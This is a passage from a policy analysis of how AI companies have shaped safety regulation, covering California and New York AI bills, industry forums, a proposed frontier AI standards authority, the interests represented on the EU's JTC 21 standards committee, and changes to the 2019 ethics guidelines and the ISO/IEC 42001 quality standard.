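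Anthropic, by contrast, offered in July 2024 to support the bill if Wiener amended it, above all by removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener narrowed that power considerably in August and dropped a proposed new regulator. He said the changes addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, also said the state should probably pass it.

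This case of dilution is unusually well documented. Anthropic, a company with access, stated its preference in writing, and the sponsor changed the text and named Anthropic as a reason. However, Anthropic argued on the merits that regulators knew too little to prescribe safety measures in advance and that liability would let developers find better ones. It also ended up closer to supporting a binding law than its main competitors did.

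Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Company lobbying may have influenced him, but so may opposition from academics and members of Congress. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had asked him to sign the bill, so an employer's position doesn't reliably show what its researchers think.

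The companies' opposition is evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory, in which they welcome rules on existential risk as a harmless substitute for rules on bias. It is also evidence against the idea that large developers support any safety law that might hurt smaller ones. It fits Ochigame's account better, because the companies made voluntary pledges on the same subject but resisted a law that imposed audits and liability.

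Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year. Anthropic endorsed it, pointing out that leading developers already published such frameworks. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made safety agreements with the federal government.

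New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, legislators passed a version that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $1 million before signing the act that December. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it, while asking for a federal law. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI regulation.

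Later proposals go further than SB 53 on audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of whether a company follows its own safety framework. A proposed federal bill would have auditors also judge whether the company's measures are adequate, although the draft would not force it to follow their advice. The requirements range roughly from publishing a plan, to proving that the company follows it, to having an outsider judge whether it is adequate. A company that supports publication but opposes the adequacy audit probably wants to remain the judge of its own safety measures.

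### The bodies that companies founded

Companies can also create their own forum. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study and develop good practice. It recruited universities and campaign groups as partners, and planned to divide its board equally between companies and others. In a 2019 report, it concluded that American courts should not rely on algorithmic risk scores to decide whether to jail people before trial. This recommendation on bias was restrictive, but the founders did not depend on selling those scores.

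Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society's role was shrinking, and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, which the Partnership had not endorsed. In the Partnership's defence, most of its partners were non-profits, and a forum that includes companies and their critics will rarely agree to ban something the companies sell, though this also limits what such a forum can achieve. The letter is valuable evidence because it came from a participant with no product to protect, but it can't show what the companies would have done without the Partnership.

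Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum supports safety research and develops common practices for the most advanced models. Only companies that build such models can be members, so organisations like Access Now cannot join. This restriction makes it easier for members to exchange sensitive technical information, but they also choose which risks to work on.

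### The standards authority planned in 2026

Hassabis's July 2026 essay proposed a stronger body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private body that polices Wall Street with the industry's money, overseen by a federal regulator. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the US could require models to pass them before being sold there. The body could even coordinate a slowdown. Industry would probably supply most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computers and staff whom companies also want to hire.

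Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. The body would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would help design the tests until the body could write its own and keep them secret. On paper, the costs would fall mainly on the companies making the proposal, as in the audit example with an exemption. A rival would face them only once its models were good enough to compete with theirs.

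Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei favoured a stricter arrangement, in which a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation would have power from the first day to block a model's release.

In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. A draft order to create one failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). An executive order in June, which asked developers for early access to new models, was already weaker than an earlier draft (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

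Other companies seem to have contributed to its failure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). In a longer account on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 writes that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected in public, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. If this is right, commercial interests helped to defeat a safety proposal that three of the largest AI developers supported, so it makes little sense here to analyse the industry as a single unit.

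The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies held talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

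Its planned functions are narrower than those Hassabis proposed. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices, and certify auditors. The working group had not settled the membership rules or decided whether the authority should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. Stan notes that the plan specified no enforcement powers. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the independent testing group METR, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list.

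The companies say they back common rules because competition prevents any of them from being careful alone. Hassabis described an intense commercial and geopolitical race in which AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. If one developer delays a model for a month of tests, customers can go to another, but a common rule removes that disadvantage. Their motives are therefore hard to tell apart, because a developer that sincerely wants more testing and one that wants to restrain its rivals would both ask for a rule that binds everybody.

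Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate". He argued against leaving a small group of Silicon Valley companies in charge (The Canadian Press, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, 2026). Cohere has its own interest in the matter, since it markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers (Riehl, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*, 2026).

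The plan's initial scope slightly weakens the cartel charge. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, so they would not pay for tests that the founders faced. But they could later be subject to standards that the founders had already written. Critics within the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would struggle to influence its rules.

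The lack of a government overseer is a more serious weakness. FINRA answers to a public regulator, while the planned authority would answer to nobody outside the industry. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. But the companies first sought a version with federal involvement, so its absence is only weak evidence that they wanted to escape supervision.

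Cooperation between competitors also carries a legal risk. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, and asked to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Amodei called on 12 September for a slowdown and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed that day. The suit challenges the alleged slowdown, not the standards authority, but a body with power to coordinate a slowdown would invite the same complaint.

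The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules or an exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. The law thus makes it risky for companies to agree privately on the restraint that some safety researchers want, though they remain free to lobby for it.

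The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched it, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the subscribers' claim.

### How to recognise sincere support

A company's support for a safety rule is most informative when the rule burdens the company more than its rivals. A large developer that supports an audit with an exemption for small firms meets this condition, at least in the simple example above. Amodei's proposed agency meets it in part, because the agency could block Anthropic's own models, but it could also block those of Anthropic's closest competitors. A coordinated slowdown is harder to classify because every participant would lose sales, but whichever company is ahead when it starts may keep its lead.

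A company's support for a costly rule is good evidence of its priorities only if the rule is also likely to take effect. An executive risks little by endorsing a strict law that has no chance of passing, so spending money or political goodwill on it is stronger evidence than writing an essay. Private lobbying is better evidence than public statements for the same reason. OpenAI's messages to EU officials revealed more about its priorities than Altman's speeches did.

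A company that supports a weak rule when a strict one is close to passing may be trying to stop the strict one. If no law is likely, the same support is harder to dismiss as strategy. The White House had already retreated when the three companies decided to proceed without the government in September 2026, which makes it more likely that they were sincere. But several Democratic leaders and candidates were calling for sweeping regulation, and a functioning industry body would give the companies an argument against it.

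Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed, but his positions also followed what policymakers in Washington were open to.

None of these tests can show whether a rule is good. Sunday closing laws could be wise or foolish whatever bootleggers earned from them, and an audit that protects a large developer's market share may still catch a dangerous model. The best evidence that the planned authority's founders are sincere would be if one of them delayed a profitable model because of the authority's tests while competitors outside the scheme kept selling theirs.

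## Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee, and who controls it

The European Commission, a public body, oversees JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's harmonised standards, whereas the industry's planned authority has no public overseer. But outsiders can't look up whom JTC 21's members work for, and even CEN-CENELEC's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Two attempts to count the members by the interests they represent produced different answers about whether industry has a majority.

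### Two counts of the members

Corporate Europe Observatory published the first count of people involved in the committee, JTC21, in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through speaker profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. The text of the investigation does not classify the other 29.

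Companies and consultancies together made up 78 of the 143, or 55%. More than half of the company representatives came from European businesses, most of which had one person each. Among the largest technology firms, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one, or about a tenth of the 143 in total. Some insiders told the group that these firms dominate the committee, but if they do, their influence must come from something other than their number of representatives.

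The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, though several sources told them the list seemed accurate. They saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others, which seems optimistic because committee work can help a consultant win clients but does less for a civil servant. A LinkedIn search could well overrepresent consultants as a result.

The second count came from JTC 21 itself, whose task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the working groups. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gave no response rate, no figure for any single category and no definition of an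 independent. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's platform, which requires a login.

The Commission had acknowledged that industry was in the majority nine weeks before the questionnaire went out, and civil society groups are unlikely to have recruited enough experts in that time to reverse it. The two counts probably differ because they classified people differently or reached different people.

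### Why the counts may disagree

Neither side has explained the difference, but judging from the published figures, the most likely cause is how the consultants were classified. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with industry, and its sources suggested that large companies pay some of them to speak in the national bodies of countries where the companies have no office. A self-employed consultant might reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Moving all 24 consultants out of industry cuts its share of the 143 people from 55% to 38%. Industry would then have a majority only if at least 18 of the 29 unclassified people belonged to it.

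The members whom the LinkedIn search missed could also change whether industry has a majority. The Commission put the total at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and a non-industry majority would require that at most 99 members come from industry. The researchers had already found 78, so no more than 21 of the missing 57 could come from industry.

| | If consultants count as industry | If consultants count as independent |
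|---|---|---|
| Industry members among the 143 | 78 (55%) | 54 (38%) |
| Most industry members possible among the missing 57, given a non-industry majority of 200 | 21 (37%) | 45 (79%) |

If consultants count as industry, a non-industry majority requires the missing members to be noticeably less likely to come from industry than the visible ones. This is possible, especially if civil servants seldom mention the committee online. It is slightly easier if the committee is larger. With 250 members, up to 46 of the missing 107 (43%) could come from industry without changing the majority. If consultants count as independent, a non-industry majority is easy to believe.

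The result also depends on who answered. If 110 of 200 members represented industry, and 40% of them replied compared with 60% of the others, the replies would come from 44 industry members and 54 others. A committee with an industry majority would then appear to have a 55% majority from outside industry. Civil society members may have been keener to reply, because a trade union representative chaired the group that ran the questionnaire and its purpose was to make the committee more inclusive.

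Neither way of classifying consultants is quite right. A consultant who advises a vendor of hiring software might oppose an 80% limit on the client's behalf, while one who sells compliance advice might welcome it because clients would need help to meet it. CEN-CENELEC could settle much of the dispute by publishing the number of replies in each category, without identifying anybody.

### What the confidentiality rules cover

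Part of the secrecy comes from CEN-CENELEC's Code of Conduct, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes as committing participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. An expert from a non-profit organisation told the group that the rules were too broad even to allow discussion of who was on the committee. The European Commission quotes a longer passage, in which the rule is narrower. It applies to participants who use information they received that is not in the official minutes, and it lets them name others who have consented. This resembles the common rule at policy meetings that people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The longer passage does not obviously stop CEN-CENELEC from publishing a membership list with the members' consent.

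The rules on documents are stricter, and working papers should not leave the participating bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to every ongoing project, and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, and speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country. An expert who hears an objection to a clause may therefore not know which company is paying the person who raised it. This is a serious obstacle to testing for commercial filtering, because an investigator needs to link each objection to an interest, which might be impossible even with the minutes.

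JTC 21 has still been more open than most standards committees. Sebastian Hallensleben, its chair, published a dashboard of its projects in autumn 2024 and called the step highly unusual. The committee also has a public website, and the trade unions' newsletter about its work had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Ombudsman's inquiry.

### How a few experts can outweigh many

Experts in the working groups speak for themselves and their employers, so a company with several people in the room can make its view look widely shared. One experienced expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and made very similar points, although "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled seeing an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for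 the same company. Both accounts are recollections, and one is anonymous, but the rules do not seem to prevent either practice.

Most members probably do little of the work. An officer on one national AI committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A company that pays one expert to draft full time may therefore have more influence than a dozen members who attend occasionally. This can also help civil society, whose few experts were very active in the working groups and told the investigators that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

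In autumn 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC gave active experts an even larger role. According to ETUC, it provided for small drafting groups of experts who were already active, and allowed standards to be published without a formal vote if they passed the enquiry vote. Under this procedure, members who join late or rarely attend have less chance to change a text, whoever employs them. A country that wants an 80% limit may not get another vote after the enquiry.

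Outsiders could comment on the draft bias standard from October 2026 (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). By then the active experts had already written a complete text, so commenters had to argue for changing it.

### The national committees behind the votes

Countries hold the votes, so a company that wants to influence a vote has to work through a national mirror committee. A firm with branches in several countries can join the national standards body in each, and the membership fees are small for a multinational. Experts usually also pay their own travel and hotel costs, which is harder for a charity. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that in Google's position he would "send my best people to Germany, France, and then echo everywhere".

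Few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, but the group examined three. In France, more than half the members came from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% came from civil society. In Britain, more than half of the 89 members came from industry, about a fifth from academia, and only two people from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the list included more branches of the Dutch company Philips than civil society organisations.

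These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from the national bodies' own information. They also cover the people who decide how countries vote. Even if the questionnaire is accurate and most of JTC 21's experts come from outside industry, companies may have a majority in the committees that instruct the voters. Data from three countries can't establish this for the whole of Europe, and the British committee has less influence than its size suggests. EUbusiness reports that, under an amendment to EU standardisation law, national bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area take the key decisions on standards the Commission requests, which leaves Britain out.

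Having staff on these committees in many countries helps a vendor stop a proposal more than it helps the vendor get one adopted. The vendor can block agreement without a majority, and doing so in ten countries might turn several votes for an 80% limit into abstentions. Winning votes for its own clause is harder because other members can block agreement too.

Company employees also lead some national delegations. Microsoft's staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, but an anonymous JTC 21 expert said the way it is presented matters: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object." A delegate can also support a proposal without enthusiasm, or ask a well-timed question. Minutes would rarely show this kind of influence, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

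### Convenors, editors and hosts

Small Business Standards, the EU-funded body that represents small firms, holds the convenorship of JTC 21's working group on operational aspects, so the person who judges consensus there does not answer to large companies such as Microsoft or Google. The group develops the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets the requirements), which the European Commission describes as among the main standards for the AI Act.

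This is good evidence that the largest technology firms don't control every important post. It is weaker evidence against commercial influence in general, because small vendors sell hiring software too. An 80% limit could cost them a larger share of their sales than it would cost a multinational, so a convenor who represents small firms might have as much reason to dislike it.

The trade unions' role is a better counter-example. ETUC and Small Business Standards proposed the inclusiveness task group, which JTC 21 set up in January 2023, and an ETUC representative has chaired it since. A representative of ANEC, the EU-funded consumer body, became co-chair more recently. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS, the environmental body, mostly monitors the work. Other civil society groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network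 of European equality bodies. The task group has proposed measures to widen participation, but unlike the working groups, it doesn't write the technical requirements.

Money limits what these organisations can do. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million for specific projects. These sums total about €4.2 million and cover standards on every subject, from toys to machinery. According to a Commission evaluation, EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory found the funding often insufficient, and one non-profit expert said it took nine months just to get access to documents. Both findings about funding could be right, since the grants may cover the work the organisations do now but not all the work they would need to do.

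Editors prepare the text of the standards, and large companies have a clearer advantage in this role at international level. JTC 21 bases much of its work on material from SC 42, the AI standards committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's dashboard closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO and IEC standards, and six of them were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42.

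Hallensleben told the investigators that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. His remarks are useful evidence of what companies want because he was the committee's chair, not an outside critic. But an editor's first draft isn't always kept. The Commission judged the international quality management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the AI Act even though it had a Microsoft editor and strong industry support.

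Companies have also hosted or sponsored the committee's meetings. Microsoft and the Irish standards body held the February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act. Amazon's sponsorship of the Turin plenary that November drew criticism on LinkedIn from academics and civil society. These meetings need funding and can be large. About 200 people registered for the one in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). A host gains goodwill and an easy way to meet every delegation, but no extra vote. Corporate Europe Observatory does not link the Dublin or Turin meeting to a change in a draft.

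### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. She asked 13 questions in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. One question concerned an apparent contradiction. The Commission had said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, but the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*,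 that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

In its answer of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, with no vote and no part in the drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards on other subjects, but it used its own staff for the AI standards. Ernst & Young has several people on JTC 21.

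The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard and write its own specifications instead. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object after it cites one. But the Commission said it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements and the standards bodies followed the proper procedure. It could therefore reject a bias standard that fell short of the AI Act, but it probably couldn't insist on an 80% limit that the Act doesn't contain.

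The Commission conceded little on transparency. In the 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* case, the Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replied that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited. It added that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

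The Commission also rejected the rules for expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission pointed out that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a strong objection to a ban on company experts, but it does not apply to the request for disclosure, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN-CENELEC's members sell standards, so free drafts might reduce their sales, but a list of experts' employers would hardly affect them.

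Anjinho wrote in a letter of 30 April that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to include more groups, but that important issues remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes or participants' names. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to establish whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

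The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration by the Commission. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also urged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the official summary does not list. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman again directed her request to the Commission, because she has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

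The decision clears the Commission but does not settle who controls JTC 21, because Anjinho was judging how the Commission had supervised the process. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Legislators could use it to require standards bodies to publish who employs the experts who write harmonised standards and, for consultants, who their clients are.

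## What was cut or changed in European standards, guidelines and codes

To find out whether JTC 21's members changed a standard, one has to follow a proposal from an early draft to the final text. A full list of members would show only who could have changed it. Outsiders can trace proposals this way, at least in part, for three European documents: a set of 2019 ethics guidelines, the quality management standard that JTC 21 wrote instead of relying on an international one, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

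### The red lines of 2019

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from industry, half the group, because they included lobbying associations. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

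Metzinger told the journalists that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said industry members then pushed to erase the term "red lines" from the whole document. In his slides of 19 March 2019, three weeks before the Commission published the guidelines, he wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

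The drafts support his account of what changed. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an early leaked draft contained a list of "Red Lines for the application of AI" that "should not happen on EU-territory". The version published for consultation, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, dated 18 December 2018, called similar uses "critical concerns" and stated that members had not agreed how far these uses raised concerns. So the consultation can't have caused the main dilution, which happened before it began.

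| Proposed red line | Published draft, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when disproportionate; people should ideally be able to opt out | Bans social scoring |
| Identification by facial recognition | Raises strong concerns where existing law does not clearly justify it | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
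| AI that hides what it is | People must always know, or be able to find out, that they are dealing with a machine | Allows such systems but requires disclosure |
| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Does not apply to military AI |

Other participants confirm parts of Metzinger's account. Ursula Pachl, who represented the consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members played down the risks of AI. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, as the person who got the term "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, Daniel Leufer said that his organisation, Access Now, which also belonged to the group, had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines. Metzinger, Pachl and Leufer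 all wanted stricter rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same account from a company member would be. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

The December draft had a section on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AI that improves itself without supervision. It described them as improbable but potentially very harmful, and noted that the section had been "highly controversial". In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Häggström (2019) recalls drafting text with Metzinger that the final version left out. But in this case the known opponents were academics. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section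 stayed. Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, so the opposition was not wholly independent of industry, but many AI researchers in 2019 thought such scenarios were science fiction. The guidelines kept only a footnote saying that some members took the risks seriously and many others found them unrealistic.

There is good evidence that companies had access to the drafting and that the red lines were changed. The evidence that companies wanted the change and acted to get it comes from participants' recollections, with no emails or written comments from the companies. The evidence that the change depended on their actions is the weakest. The AI Act's legislators later wrote police exceptions into the ban on facial recognition and left out military AI altogether, which suggests that governments would have resisted at least two of the four red lines even without Digitaleurope's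 involvement. Bergmann's role also shows that a company employee could help to write the prohibitions.

Metzinger accused the participants of "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The group did delay its discussion of possible laws, interrupting it in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. But the voluntary guidelines did not replace a law, even if companies hoped they would. The EU adopted the AI Act five years after the guidelines, and the legal scholar Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, finds that the expert group's work notably influenced it. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

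Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere. They were voluntary, so even a red line would not have stopped anyone from building the systems it ruled out. But supporters of red lines lost an early official statement that some uses of AI are unacceptable, which might have made a broader legal ban easier to win.

### A standard that protects the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Large technology companies reportedly wanted it to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. The main objection concerned the meaning of "risk".

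ISO's general definition of risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The effect can be good or bad, so a missed business opportunity also counts. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a vendor's hiring software shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The vendor estimates a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing €2 million, an expected loss of €100,000, while retraining the model would cost €300,000. If risk means risk to the organisation, the bias is worth tolerating. But if 50,000 women apply, 10,000 are shortlisted instead of the 15,000 who would be at the men's rate, and the other 5,000 lose that chance whether or not anybody sues. An anonymous expert who worked on both the European and the international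 committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights inappropriately. The expert said nobody had challenged it at international level until Europeans saw it in the context of a law.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI may affect individuals and society, so a company that follows it can't ignore applicants completely. But the standard has other gaps. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. BSI found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities. The standard has controls for managing data, but an organisation can choose which to apply.

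A company conforms to a standard if it does everything the text says it "shall" do, even if it ignores everything it "should" do. Recommendations therefore can't support the legal presumption of conformity. If a standard only recommended testing for bias, the hiring vendor could skip the test, truthfully claim to follow the standard, and be presumed to have met a legal duty to look for bias. International AI standards often contain little besides recommendations, which the anonymous expert blamed on lobbying by technology companies.

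The same expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 the European standard. The standard's editor, from Microsoft, was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Other experts thought the standard fitted the AI Act badly. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, explained that it covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act covers products. The Act does so because it borrows from EU product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. It ended with an agreement to go through the text line by line, keeping what suited the Act and departing from the rest.

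The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that its request to CEN and CENELEC already contained clear provisions on the use of international standards. It confirmed that ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act, notably on risk. This led to a separate European standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC also adopted the international standard in March 2026, as Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records. Companies can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise their work, but it gives them no presumption of conformity with the Act.

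This outcome is hard to reconcile with complete capture. If the anonymous expert is right, the largest technology companies had access, a clear preference and a well-placed editor, and still didn't get the text they wanted. The committee's experts resisted before the Commission publicly confirmed their objection, so the Commission's supervision was not the only check. The companies may have gained the year's delay, though a sincere dispute over an unsuitable text would also have taken time.

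### Why the remaining standards are late and vague

Gornet interviewed experts from JTC 21 for her doctoral thesis. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. Her findings support what Corporate Europe Observatory heard from its sources, and she was not campaigning against the companies.

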